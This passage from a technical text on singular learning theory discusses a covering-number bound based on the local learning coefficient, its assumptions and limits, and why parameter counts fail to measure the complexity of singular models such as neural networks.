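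Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, take a first step towards a theorem for other learners. They point out that the link between the local learning coefficient and the error of trained networks has so far been empirical. Their result concerns covering numbers, which are a standard tool for limiting the gap between training error and error on new data. The covering number at scale $\tau$ is the smallest number of functions such that every function in a set is within $\tau$ of one of them. For the loss functions of the networks near a perfect fit $w_0$, Muta and Imaizumi prove that it is at most

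$$\Big(1+\frac{C}{\tau-\rho}\Big)^{2\lambda(w_0)}\quad\text{for every }\tau>\rho,$$

where $\lambda(w_0)$ is the local learning coefficient and $C$ and $\rho$ are positive constants. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, and the logarithm of the covering number is proportional to $\lambda(w_0)$.

The restriction to scales above $\rho$ leaves a term of order $\rho$ in the error bound, however many examples there are, because the usual way of deriving such a bound from a covering number adds a term proportional to the scale. The constants may also depend on the size of the network. The theorem assumes a realizable truth and a loss that is analytic in the parameters, which excludes ReLU networks. It applies only in a neighbourhood of a perfect fit and does not show that training ends there.

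To extend the argument to gradient descent, someone would have to prove that training reaches a region where the local learning coefficient is small, even as the network grows. They would also need an error bound for the single network at the end of training, with constants that do not grow with the number of surplus units. The bound would have to apply when there are fewer examples than parameters. Fukumizu found strong overtraining in linear networks with surplus hidden units, which shows that the first two steps cannot hold for every way of training.

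### Counting parameters

These objections don't make the parameter count a good measure of complexity. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* traces this use of the count to statistical theory for identifiable models, in which different parameters always give different distributions. Even for these models, the count can measure complexity poorly at ordinary sample sizes, as the tanh network with fixed input weights shows.

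The exact formulas for linear networks and one-input tanh networks prove that counting parameters does not give the learning coefficient of a singular model, as do the upper bounds of Kurumadani and of Nagayasu and Watanabe. Exact coefficients are also known for some models other than neural networks. Aoyagi credits Rusakov and Geiger with the coefficients of naive Bayesian networks, which are simple classifiers with a hidden class variable, and Zwiernik with those of tree-shaped models with hidden variables.

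A network of squared units with fixed output weights and 10,000 parameters has a learning coefficient of 2,500 for one true function and 27.5 for another, so no formula based on the parameter count alone can give the coefficient.
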